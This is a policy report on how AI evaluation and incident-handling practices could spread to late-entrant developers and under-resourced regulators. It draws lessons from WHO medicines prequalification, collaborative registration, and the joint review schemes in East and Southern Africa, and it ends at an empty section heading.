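# Spreading AI safety practices to late-entrant developers and weak regulators

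## Late-entrant developers, weak regulators and the ways a safety practice can travel

Developers and governments use two main practices to keep advanced AI models from doing serious harm. Before a model's release, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. After release, they use incident handling, which means detecting, reporting, investigating and correcting harm or near-harm that an AI system causes. A few companies and government institutes, chiefly in the United States and the United Kingdom, developed most of the methods for both. Other companies have since begun building advanced models, and people use those models in countries whose governments have almost nobody trained to test them. Spreading the methods to these companies and governments is partly an AI problem and partly an old regulatory problem that medicines authorities have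 worked on since the 1960s.

### Who came late

A late-entrant developer is a company or laboratory that began building advanced AI models, or publishing safety practices for them, after the first leading firms. The most important in December 2026 are Chinese companies, including Alibaba and MiniMax, that release open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counted the influential models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and traced 2,014 (50.3%) to China and 995 (24.8%) to the United States.

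China also leads the late entrants in capability. A summary from Fudan University puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7% in 2026, with the lead changing hands several times since early 2025. The summary warns against judging real-world capacity from a single benchmark. But Chinese firms were later to adopt safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for testing their models for severe risks and responding to any they find.

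Open weights make it harder to say who has to adopt a safety practice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that other parties can fine-tune an open model, build it into their own products and pass it on. A practice that only the original developer follows therefore covers only part of the model's life.

Developers in the Gulf, South Korea, India and elsewhere trail China. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a small number of countries still account for most advanced model development and large-scale computing, but more governments now want their own models, data and infrastructure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and Nigeria, among others, and scores each on factors such as economic weight, computing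 infrastructure and diplomacy. The scores range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, and adjacent scores differ by at most 0.55, so there is no obvious place to divide strong countries from weak ones.

Late developers and weak regulators are not always found in the same country. South Korea has had a general AI law in force since January 2026, and Zeng and colleagues rank its governance ahead of its AI industry. India is closer to the reverse. It has the second-largest share among the BRICS group of large emerging economies on five of eight measures of AI development, yet Zeng and colleagues place it among the "foundation seekers", countries that score low in nearly every area and are particularly weak in the tools of governance.

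### What a weak regulator looks like

A weak regulator has a legal duty to oversee a product but too little staff, money, skill or legal power to do it alone. Bangladesh may soon have seven such regulators under the national AI policy its government released in early 2026, which also includes mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, write in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that new agencies in Dhaka start with officials on loan from other ministries. The planned National Data Governance Authority, they write, will probably open with about a dozen, most of whom have no background in machine learning. The government's major databases cannot exchange data with one another.

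Indonesia launched an AI strategy in 2020 that covers five sectors and runs to 2045, but the AI Ethics Council it called for still did not exist in April 2026. In 2024 the country suffered a major breach of its National Data Centre while it was introducing facial recognition for law enforcement with no legal framework for it.

Despite the article's title, the Bangladeshi and Indonesian documents are a policy and a strategy, not statutes. Even an unenforced law gives a future regulator powers it could use, which a strategy does not. But legislation is spreading too. All 40 countries that Zeng and colleagues examined had a national AI strategy by 2025, and 26 had passed a general AI law or were preparing one. A larger comparison, the Global Index on Responsible AI, covers 135 countries. Laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools behind them, according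 to the press release for the index's second edition, reproduced in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

How large is the shortfall? The figure in circulation puts middle-income countries over 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in the capacity to carry out regulation. Chowdhury and Das cite it from the AGILE Index, and an earlier commentary, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), attributes it to the index's institutional dimension. It deserves some caution. The index has four main parts, and none of the group averages that Zeng and colleagues give for them differs by anything like 40 points:

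| Part of the AGILE Index 2025 | High-income average | Middle-income average |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

The 20-point gap on governance instruments is the safer figure, though a narrower dimension within one of these parts could still show a gap of 40. The governance instruments score mostly measures strategies, legislation and membership of international bodies, so a country can do well on it without enforcing anything.

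The World Internet Conference's assessment comes closer to measuring enforcement, because its assessors required records of actual investigations, exercises or responses before they credited a country with carrying out a rule. They graded 24 countries, including Indonesia and India, on 22 indicators. Countries in the top two of five grades have what the assessors call "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reach that level for setting and updating standards, and more than half for laws, policies and ethical rules. Fewer than 40% reach it for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) and related testing, and about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses.

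Those results fit the account from Dhaka, but the assessment has limitations. The assessors worked from public documents and counted missing evidence as a "no", which lowers the scores of governments that publish little. Only three of the 24 countries are in the lower-middle-income or low-income groups. Zeng and Lu, who led the AGILE Index, were also in the writing group for this assessment, so the index and the assessment are not independent checks on each other. Still, better disclosure alone seems unlikely to close the gap between more than half and a quarter.

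A jurisdiction's wealth does not determine whether its regulators are weak. The European Union gave its 27 member states until August 2025 to put governance arrangements in place for its AI Act, but Chowdhury and Das count only eight that had formally designated national enforcement bodies. The Union does have an AI Office of about 140 people to fall back on.

*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) separates four shortages that discussions of "capacity" often treat as one: infrastructure and access, technical talent, meaningful participation in international forums, and the institutional ability to turn international norms into domestic enforcement. Each needs a different remedy. For example, a seat on a standards committee helps a country participate internationally but doesn't make up for its officials' lack of machine-learning experience.

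### What has to travel

An evaluation needs tools, skilled staff and access to the model. Tools are easy to get because researchers post many benchmarks and test sets online, but skilled staff are harder to find. A model may fail a dangerous task only because the tester prompted it badly or gave it no software to work with, so evaluators spend much of their effort on elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows its real ability. A regulator that downloads a benchmark and skips this step may get a reassuring score that is little evidence of what the model can do. The World Internet Conference links uneven progress in red-teaming and safety research to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. It also warns that the same model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and risk categories, which makes it harder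 for a country to reuse a foreign result.

An outside tester needs the company's cooperation to examine a closed model, but needs only the download and enough computing power to examine an open-weight one. A small regulator could therefore, in principle, examine a leading open-weight Chinese model more freely than a closed American one, though it may not have anyone able to do so.

Richer governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced AI models. Some of these institutes have since changed their names. The British institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on its evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. In November 2024, a group of institutes founded what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network), and they have run joint tests.

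Incident handling needs detection, a duty to report, and someone able to act, and countries often have one without the others. About two-thirds of the countries in the World Internet Conference's sample have stable arrangements for monitoring risk signals, around 40% for emergency response and recovery, and roughly a quarter for incident reporting. Fewer than 30% have them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. The reporting figure may be somewhat low because the assessors counted only rules that mention AI, not general cybersecurity duties that might cover some of the same events.

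Detection alone can also mislead. The best-known international count, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collects cases from media reports and sorts them automatically. It will miss harm in places where few journalists cover AI, and a news story does not oblige a company to explain what went wrong. A country needs a legal duty to report, and an authority with the power to demand a correction and the knowledge to tell whether it worked. When the developer is abroad, the authority also needs someone there who will respond.

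### Four ways to borrow regulatory work

The World Health Organization's guidance on good reliance practices defines terms for the ways medicines regulators can use one another's work (WHO, 2021). Medical device regulators still refer to it, most recently in a document from their international forum (IMDRF, 2026).

Reliance means giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while keeping responsibility for one's own decision. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does this when a company wants to change the label or some aspect of the quality of a medicine already on sale. If one of five foreign reference agencies has approved the identical change, the company submits proof of that approval and the approved label, and the Authority makes its own decision through a shorter process.

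With recognition, an authority goes further and accepts another authority's decision in place of its own. Mexico's medicines regulator accepts marketing authorisations from certain foreign agencies, which need not accept Mexico's in return. Mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's decisions, usually rests on a binding agreement. Each side must first show that its system is equivalent to the other's, which takes a lot of time and money.

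In work-sharing, several regulators assess one application together, and each then decides for its own country. They can split the dossier, the evidence a manufacturer submits to get a medicine approved, so that one regulator examines manufacturing quality while another examines the clinical data. The manufacturer may then get a single list of questions instead of several. Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom share work through the ACCESS Consortium, which a group of medium-sized regulators formed in 2007.

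Capacity building is training, funding and institutional support meant to let an authority do the work itself. WHO's guidance mentions it several times but has no glossary entry for it. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, offers a modest version by letting experts from other countries' authorities observe and take part in its assessments of medicines meant for global health.

The mechanisms overlap. An authority that reads a good foreign assessment may learn how to write one, and WHO wants regulators to use reliance to "maintain and build local capacity". But WHO also says that reliance uses capacity. The relying authority must verify that the product it is reviewing is essentially the same as the one the foreign agency assessed, and check whether the conclusions hold locally, where patients may have other illnesses and the climate may spoil a tablet sooner. This work requires senior, competent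 staff. Full assessment reports are often confidential, and getting one can require the manufacturer's consent or an agreement between the agencies. Reliance also requires spending on new laws, procedures and training before it saves any money.

Weak regulators have the most to gain from relying on other regulators' work, but they may be the least able to use it. When WHO surveyed the practice, it found reliance especially common among well-resourced authorities. WHO advises building trust in phases, starting with lower-risk products and the exchange of reports, then moving on to joint assessment.

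Some governments also fear that reliance will dilute their authority to decide, according to the *Reg Reliance Report 2026* (2026) from APACMed, an Asia-Pacific trade association for medical technology. The relying authority can always reach a different conclusion formally, but in practice an agency with twelve staff will seldom overrule one with thousands. Ministers are presumably aware of this.

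### Why look at medicines

Medicines are a useful comparison because regulators in poorer countries have long faced much the same problems with them. Companies elsewhere make many of the products, judging them takes scarce expertise, and a bad one can hurt many people before anybody traces the cause. Authorities have been trying remedies for decades. WHO introduced a certification scheme for medicines in international trade in 1969, and the European Union began a mutual recognition procedure for marketing authorisations in 1995. The tasks also match reasonably well. Reviewing a dossier and inspecting a factory against good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines, are both something like evaluating a model. Pharmacovigilance, the work of collecting and acting on reports of harm from medicines already in use, is the closest equivalent to incident handling. WHO also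 assesses medicines and vaccines centrally through its prequalification programme, which aid purchasers and national regulators use. AI developers keep updating their products, and how well the comparison holds despite that is a question for the AI proposals themselves.

### Four questions for every case

The medicines schemes and the AI schemes differ in almost every detail, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

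1. Why did the late entrant take part? It may have wanted a market, money, a good name or real help, or the law may have left it no choice. The motive affects what will carry over to AI, because a scheme that worked by opening a market will not work where there is no market to open. Outsiders have motives too. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy drew on a Google report that recommended cloud services, which Google sells, and Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development, according to Chowdhury and Das.

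2. Did practice change, or only paper? APACMed complains that some reliance programmes measure themselves by "vanity metrics" such as the number of agreements signed. Even the existence of an office can be hard to establish from a distance. A World Bank blog post credits Rwanda with a dedicated Responsible AI Office, while Chowdhury and Das reported in April 2026 that the office had yet to open. The posts may describe different dates, or the Bank may have counted an office that existed only in a plan.

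3. Did quality or speed improve? WHO suggests that regulators track costs saved, the time products take to reach the market, and staff moved to riskier work. Speed is much the easier of the two to measure, and an authority can always get faster by checking less. For AI the corresponding test of quality would be whether an evaluation finds dangerous abilities that a developer had missed, or whether an incident report leads to a repair.

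4. Did it last without outside money? WHO asks authorities to give reliance a sustainable funding model from the start, so that it does not undermine their finances or competence. Plans for AI oversight can begin a long way from that. Rwanda's government expected its AI policy to cost $76.5 million over five years, and by 2023 it had raised $1.2 million.

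## WHO prequalification of medicines: one central assessment used by many countries

WHO started prequalification, its central assessment of health products, in 1987 because UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, needed to know which vaccines it could safely buy. WHO added medicines in 2001 in response to the HIV epidemic. Products that are assessed favourably go on a public list, which held more than 1,700 products at the end of 2025. Listing a product does not authorise its sale, because WHO is not a regulator. According to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026), 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. The list lets those countries, and the agencies that buy for them, share one assessment.

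### From dossier to listing

A manufacturer can apply only for a type of product that WHO's disease programmes have expressed interest in. It submits a dossier, and assessors check the manufacturing process, the test results and, for a generic copy, the evidence that the body absorbs it the same way as the original. Many of the assessors are outside experts who meet every two months, including staff of national regulators. Inspectors check the factory against good manufacturing practice and sometimes also visit the contractor that ran the clinical studies.

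WHO counted 186 inspections across all product types in 2025, according to its annual report, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). For about 50 of them, WHO reviewed the findings of another trusted authority's inspectors instead of visiting. The visits were concentrated in China and India, the main suppliers.

Once a product passes, WHO lists it and publishes summaries of the assessment and inspection reports. After that, a manufacturer that wants to change a production site or an ingredient supplier has to tell WHO. In 2025, WHO reviewed more than 500 changes to medicines and their active ingredients. It also puts older products through requalification (75 that year), reinspects factories, and follows up complaints and recalls. It can suspend a product or take it off the list.

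If a strict national regulator has already approved the product, WHO can use that regulator's evaluation and do a much shorter assessment of its own. This route has existed since the programme began, according to *PQT/MED* (2025), a notice from WHO's medicines team. In 2025 WHO used a new form of this route to prequalify the first versions of lenacapavir, a long-acting HIV-prevention drug, in 36 days.

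### Why manufacturers apply

Manufacturers apply for prequalification mainly to reach buyers. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the vaccine alliance Gavi, UNICEF and other agencies spend billions of dollars a year on health products. They generally accept only products with WHO prequalification or approval from a regulator that WHO has graded as advanced, according to *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026), a paper from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* (Bassat, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) lists other benefits, including easier registration in some countries, technical help, and credibility with regulators.

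WHO cannot fine a company or close its factory, so enforcement depends on purchasers. A company that loses its listing can lose its biggest customers. WHO credits the programme with raising manufacturing standards in low- and middle-income countries, where companies now make over 40% of prequalified medicines and half of prequalified vaccines. Those shares show that late entrants can meet the standard, but it is harder to know how many would have met it without the tenders.

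Purchasers gain too. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* (Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman, 2019) cites an external assessment which estimated that each dollar spent on the programme saved $30 to $40 in procurement costs. Any such estimate depends on a guess about what purchasers would have bought, and at what price, without the list.

Some manufacturers want to apply but cannot. A vaccine is eligible only if WHO considers the regulator in the country of manufacture "functional". Incepta, a Bangladeshi company, won a national licence for an oral cholera vaccine in 2020. In January 2026, Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo wrote that the vaccine was still ineligible because Bangladesh's regulator had not reached that status. The rule is understandable, since somebody has to monitor production between WHO's visits, but it means a weak regulator can keep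 its own country's manufacturers out of the market.

### Registering the same product in each country

A listed medicine still needs permission from each country where it goes on sale, except where donor programmes obtain a waiver. Registering a new product in sub-Saharan Africa has historically taken four to seven years on average, Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo report, against six to twelve months in high-income countries. To shorten this, WHO introduced collaborative registration in 2013, after a pilot with Zimbabwe and nine other countries. The steps come from WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*:

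1. The national regulator signs a participation agreement, and each official who will see the files signs a confidentiality undertaking.
2. The manufacturer consents, country by country, to WHO sharing its reports. It then applies to the national regulator with the same dossier that WHO approved, updated for any changes since, and declares any differences. The usual national fees apply.
3. If the regulator agrees to use the procedure for that product, WHO gives the named officials access to its assessment, inspection and test results through a secure website.
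4. The regulator decides within 90 days of getting access, and tells WHO and the manufacturer within a further 30.

Each country still makes its own decision. According to WHO slides (2017), a regulator may respond to the reports by recognising WHO's conclusion, verifying it, organising a second review, or reaching a different conclusion and justifying it. The same procedure can therefore amount to recognition in one country and reliance in another.

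The product must be the same "in all essential features" as the one WHO assessed. Otherwise the reports would be useless, because inspecting one factory provides no evidence about tablets made in another. The two products must also still match after later changes. Companies should submit each change to the national regulator within 30 days of WHO accepting it, according to guidance from DCVMN (2021), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries. WHO alerts participating regulators through the restricted website when a change in a product's status calls for action (WHO, 2018). WHO's formal rules (2016) also cover suspensions, delistings and national deregistrations.

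WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* describes a related procedure for medicines that a strict regulator has already approved. The manufacturer supplies the documents, the original regulator confirms that they are genuine, and the country aims to decide within 90 working days. Companies choose whether to use any of these routes. Miletic, Adam and colleagues, who work for drug companies and their international federation, say in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (2023) that a joint procedure has to be faster and less work than the standard one to attract companies.

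### Two HIV-prevention products in Zimbabwe

*Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* (Murombedzi, Chirinda and colleagues, 2023) describes how a regulator with limited resources used foreign assessments when approving two HIV prevention products. One was the dapivirine ring, a silicone vaginal ring that releases an antiretroviral drug over a month. In two large trials, it cut the risk of HIV infection by about 30%.

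The ring's developer, the non-profit International Partnership for Microbicides, went first to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's regulator. Since 2004 the agency has been able to give a scientific opinion on a product meant for use outside the EU, under a procedure now called EU-Medicines for all (EU-M4all). Its experts apply the same standards as for European medicines, while WHO and regulators from the target countries contribute what they know about local patients and disease. The opinion is meant to ease WHO prequalification and national approval, but it is not a licence. WHO (2018) extended the sister registration procedure to these opinions.

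The developer applied in 2017 and received a positive European opinion on 24 July 2020. WHO prequalified the ring that November. The Medicines Control Authority of Zimbabwe received the dossier on 23 February 2021 and approved the ring 133 days later, on 6 July, making Zimbabwe the first country to do so. The authority used its own abridged review instead of the collaborative procedure, relying on the European opinion and WHO prequalification. It also knew the ring already because Zimbabwean women had taken part in the trials. It had reviewed the ring's chemistry and manufacture before those trials began and received reports of adverse reactions while they ran.

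Cabotegravir, injected every two months after two initial doses, followed a year later. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it on 20 December 2021, its manufacturer applied in Zimbabwe on 28 January 2022, and the authority there approved it after 159 days. Murombedzi and colleagues credit WHO prequalification with helping both products, but their chronology records a WHO listing only for the ring. Cabotegravir qualified for expedited review because of its US approval.

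Both reviews were quick by Zimbabwean standards. Truvada, an earlier HIV drug, had taken 1,045 days. The authority's median times ranged from 516 to 1,673 days between 2003 and 2015, and by 2019 the median for new active substances was down to 473 days. But both products were high-priority and had been tested in local trials, and the account comes from the centre that ran those trials and from the authority itself. Most of the ring's regulatory timeline also came before Zimbabwe's review began. The European review took about three years, and another seven months passed between the European opinion and the application in Harare.

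Lenacapavir went faster still. In late 2025 Zambia approved it after 12 working days and Zimbabwe after 18, both using WHO's collaborative procedures.

### Do prequalified medicines pass more quality tests?

In a 2008 survey, 3 of 83 prequalified medicines (3.6%) failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified (60.4%). Bassat and colleagues, two of whom worked for the antimalarial manufacturer Novartis, cite the result as evidence that the programme is effective.

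For a purchaser, this is nearly all that matters, since buying from the list was a good way to avoid bad medicines. It is much weaker evidence that WHO's assessment made the medicines good. Companies with better factories are more likely to apply. Large donors can also pay for proper storage, so prequalified products may deteriorate less than tablets kept in a hot warehouse. Some of the failures may have been fakes, which no inspection of a genuine factory would prevent. The two groups could also differ in the drugs they contained or the places where testers bought them. The sampling method matters a good deal too, since convenience sampling in a Nigerian survey found significantly more poor-quality antimalarials than the other methods did.

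A 2010 survey in Tanzania had a better design. Researchers bought 1,737 artemisinin-based antimalarials from a nationally representative sample of private shops. The odds that a prequalified product had a substandard artemisinin ingredient were 10% of the odds for other products. For the partner drug, the figure was 4%. The equivalent figure from the 2008 counts is about 2.5%, so the advantage in Tanzania was smaller but still large. Differences between public and private supply chains cannot explain it, because every sample came from a private shop. The companies that applied may still have been better to begin with, and only a study that followed the same factories from before their applications could separate that from an effect of prequalification.

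### Registrations and deadlines

Blaschke and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Gates Foundation, which helps fund the programme, report that 36 countries and the Caribbean Community had made 403 rapid registrations through the collaborative procedure by 2018. A medicine registered in ten countries counts ten times. By the end of 2025 the total was 1,712, with 198 added that year, but that total also includes diagnostic tests, mosquito-control products and registrations under the sister procedure. Neither total has a comparison group. Many of these products would presumably have gained approval eventually, so the procedure mostly saves time.

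Countries can act on a WHO assessment very quickly in an emergency. Azatyan (2022) reports that 101 of 145 countries authorised or permitted imports of a COVID-19 vaccine within 15 days of WHO's emergency listing in February 2021. Emergency listing is a separate, faster assessment for products that do not yet have a full licence.

WHO publishes targets for its own work and for the procedure, and the results are mixed:

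| Measure | Target for 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished medicines prequalified | 40 | 46 | 48 | 32 |
| Full assessments of medicines completed within 720 days | 50% | 63% | 66% | 86% |
| Collaborative registrations of prequalified products within 90 days | 60% | 58% | 69% | 53% |
| Vaccines registered through the collaborative procedure | 35 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccine changes that received a first response within 90 days | 80% | not given | 72% | 27% |

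Nearly half of the registrations in 2025 missed the 90-day deadline that regulators accept when they agree to use the procedure for a product. Under the sister procedure, 67% were on time, up from 46% a year earlier. The procedure had hardly been used for vaccines until WHO reactivated it in 2025. The first approval took 23 working days, and 11 more were under way at the end of the year.

### A short list and a single queue

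Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that prequalified products cover only about 10% of WHO's Essential Medicines List. The programme developed around what UN agencies and large donors buy, which is mostly vaccines and treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Blaschke and colleagues note that non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes account for 71% of deaths worldwide, yet in 2019 many of the important medicines for them were not eligible for prequalification. WHO has since begun to assess insulin and some cancer treatments. Extending the programme further depends partly on WHO's resources, but manufacturers also have less reason to seek assessment of a product such as a blood-pressure tablet if no large purchaser requires it.

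Even eligible medicines wait a long time to reach the list, with a median of 473 days in 2025. WHO's median assessment time was 175 days, and manufacturers took up much of the rest answering questions and correcting faults. WHO met 45 of its 62 performance targets in 2023, according to a scorecard from GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo blame a small permanent staff that relies on consultants. Their strongest example is the first mpox vaccine. Countries and agencies that buy only from the list had to wait until WHO prequalified it in September 2024, nearly two years after people in Europe and North America had begun to receive it.

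A mistake would spread in the same way as a delay. The programme's clinical assessment group for medicines has three experts, from Canada and the United States, and its bioequivalence group has seven. If they misjudged a product, dozens of regulators would receive the same flawed report. A national regulator works from WHO's account of the evidence and has 90 days to decide. It is more likely to notice a label or storage instruction that doesn't suit local conditions than an error in the underlying analysis. However, Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo's examples are all of delay. WHO also has some chance to correct its mistakes through the inspections and complaint handling that follow a listing.

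### Does central assessment breed dependence?

If WHO or a European agency does the difficult work, national regulators may never learn to do it. *Trust Beyond Borders* (Parwani, Perehudoff and de Ruijter, 2025) makes a similar argument in a study of the European Medicines Agency and the European Patent Office. It argues that years of training and joint work lead officials in poorer countries to trust the European bodies and rely on their decisions, while Europe usually does not rely on the poorer countries' decisions. International schemes strengthen the habit by marking certain regulators as trustworthy. A regulator under pressure to be quick may then accept a decision because of the reputation of the agency that made it, without examining the decision itself.

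Ordinary European approvals are harder for other countries to rely on, because they judge a medicine's suitability for patients in Europe. Even so, thirteen authorities in Latin America and the Caribbean recognise approvals from reference regulators such as the European agency, or shorten their own reviews because of them. EU-M4all partly addresses the problem by considering local conditions and involving local regulators, but it is little used. Between 2004 and 2019 it produced ten positive opinions on new medicines, and six of those medicines received 138 approvals in 90 countries. Parwani and colleagues caution that the data do not show how many of the approvals were due to the opinions. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo count only 12 products in over two decades and attribute the low number to high fees, weak incentives and, in the past, a poor fit with prequalification. Reforms have since reduced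 some fees and improved the link with WHO.

WHO replies that collaborative registration builds skill, because officials read full assessment and inspection reports written to an international standard. WHO also involves national regulators in its own assessments and inspections. More than 40 assessors from low- and middle-income countries trained at the medicines sessions in 2025, and 56 staff of national regulators observed inspections. In recent assessment sessions 67% of the assessors came from such countries, so the central body is partly made up of the regulators it might be holding back. Zimbabwean officials have joined both assessments and inspections, and Murombedzi and colleagues think this has strengthened the country's authority. But they also report that staff turnover is high and skills are poorly retained, and they call for better pay to keep the people the partnerships have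 trained.

The disagreement is about whether a regulator that uses WHO's reports gets better or worse at judging products that WHO has never assessed. Neither side measures this, so the evidence does not settle it. WHO gives figures for the number of people trained, and Parwani and colleagues offer a theory of how trust forms, illustrated with examples.

Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo attribute dependence to the purchasers' rules instead. A company approved by a competent regulator at home may still be unable to sell to the international agencies, or to other African governments' purchasing schemes, without WHO prequalification. A government that spends years improving its regulator therefore gains little for its manufacturers. The buying power that makes companies comply with WHO's standards also weakens the case for investing in a national alternative.

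### WHO's 2025 draft revision

In March 2025 WHO published a draft revision of its procedure for medicines. The draft provides a short, document-based assessment for products approved by an advanced regulator, and a new route for products approved by regulators one grade lower, including those of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania. WHO could also skip a factory visit if a recent, satisfactory inspection report existed. WHO had long accepted strict regulators' evaluations and was already meeting its target time for abridged assessments of medicines in 2023, so Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, who welcome the draft, overstate the change when they say that it offers abridged reviews for the first time. The larger change is that WHO would rely on the work of regulators in countries like Ghana.

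Their criticisms mostly concern what the draft would leave unchanged. Collaborative registration would remain voluntary for each country, with no automatic joint review. WHO would still wait for manufacturers to apply, rather than looking for newly approved products and inviting their manufacturers to apply. It would not automatically accept recent audits by members of PIC/S, an international group of factory inspectorates. The draft also has no section on post-approval changes or safety signals that a trusted regulator has already reviewed.

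Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo want WHO to confirm a competent regulator's approval within 60 days and publish a report that other countries can adopt without further review. Purchasers would change their rules to accept products confirmed this way, and WHO would gradually move to registering other authorities' decisions. The plan would ease pressure on the single queue and give governments a reason to improve their regulators. But it would come close to the deference that worries Parwani and colleagues, and WHO could pass on the original regulator's mistakes because it would no longer repeat the scientific assessment.

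WHO is moving partly in this direction. WHO (2025) invited comments until 30 September on guidance for piloting the new routes and, according to its annual report, is now introducing them. WHO has always described prequalification as a "time-limited mechanism" that will matter less as national regulators improve, but after almost four decades it still depends on outside money from funders including the Gates Foundation, Gavi, the Global Fund, Unitaid and several governments. In 2025, amid cuts in foreign aid, the department lost 35 experienced staff. The number of finished medicines it prequalified fell by a third, although fewer or weaker applications could also have contributed. WHO now plans to revise its fees, which makers of mosquito-control products have so far not had to pay.

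## Joint medicine reviews in East and Southern Africa

Regulators in East and Southern Africa have pooled their own assessors through two work-sharing schemes, whereas WHO prequalification gives the hard assessment work to one central body. The products in these schemes are mostly generics and include cancer and blood-pressure medicines, which WHO's list has largely left out.

In *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 documents on these and similar efforts and concluded that joint work has made regulation in both regions more efficient. But they did not grade the documents' quality, and people who run or support the schemes wrote several of them.

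### The East African procedure

The East African Community, a regional bloc, began its medicines programme in 2012 with donor money. Seven authorities take part, one each from Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan and Uganda and two from Tanzania, because Zanzibar has its own. At first their staff travelled to Copenhagen to work alongside WHO's prequalification assessors. According to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, this proved unsustainable, and the sessions moved to East Africa.

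Joint reviews under the present procedure started in 2015. Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community Joint Assessment Procedure*, give the steps and the target for each:

1. The company sends one dossier to the mainland Tanzanian authority, which checks by day 10 that it is complete.
2. Tanzania schedules the review by day 45. If the factory needs an inspection, Uganda's authority leads it, which can add 180 days.
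3. Assessors from two authorities finish a first review by day 65. All seven authorities discuss it by day 90 and send the company their questions.
4. The regional secretariat receives the joint recommendation by day 270 and sends the company a final letter by day 300.
5. By day 360 the company applies to each country where it wants to sell and pays each one's fee. Each authority should then decide within 90 working days.

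The rules allow three rounds of questions, each lasting about 180 days, but the timetable has room for only one. If WHO or an advanced regulator has already approved the product, the assessors do a shorter review that relies on that approval.

Tanzania has 50 reviewers and South Sudan has four, so the larger authorities take the new and complex applications while the smaller ones check companies' answers to questions.

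*Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure at its best. Two of Roche's cancer drugs, trastuzumab and bevacizumab, had been on the American market since 1998 and 2004, but no country in the Community had registered either. Roche applied for a joint assessment in 2015, and mainland Tanzania registered both drugs within four months. Kenya and Uganda followed. Roche chose not to register them elsewhere in the region.

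### How ZaZiBoNa differs

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started ZaZiBoNa in 2013 to review medicines jointly. All four had long queues of applications and trouble keeping trained staff. The scheme now covers the 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community. Countries with a registration law and capable assessors or inspectors are active members, and the rest are observers.

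*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a joint review works. The company files the same dossier, with the usual fees, in every country where it wants to sell, including at least two active ZaZiBoNa members. One country's assessors review the dossier, another country's assessors do a second review, and WHO checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from the participating countries then discuss the product at a quarterly meeting and agree on a recommendation, usually after two cycles. Each country then decides for itself whether to register the product.

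Under ZaZiBoNa, a company therefore applies and pays nationally before the joint review, whereas in East Africa it does so afterwards. Every country the company chose already has the application when ZaZiBoNa issues a recommendation. But the scheme has no legal standing of its own and depends on national offices for its paperwork. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries Participating in the Southern African Development Community* reports that countries send a company questions about the same product at different times, which delays registration. Sithole and colleagues found that some letters were never sent.

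By October 2019, ZaZiBoNa had closed its reviews of 203 products. It recommended 56% of them and advised against 20%, and companies withdrew the rest. The median time to a recommendation met the nine-month target in every year from 2014 to 2019 except 2018, when it reached 18 months. By December 2021, the scheme had assessed 333 applications in a median of 12 months, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative Medicines Registration Initiative*. Those times exclude any national review before the joint assessment and the wait for a national decision afterwards.

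An evaluation by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman (2025), summarised by Niyibizi and colleagues, put the cost of each joint recommendation at $2,768, excluding national fees. It also found that 152 of 235 jointly assessed products (64.7%) had been registered nationally. The summary does not say how many countries registered each product or why the other 83 were not registered. If some of the 83 received negative recommendations, their absence from the market is a success for the scheme.

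### Is joint review faster?

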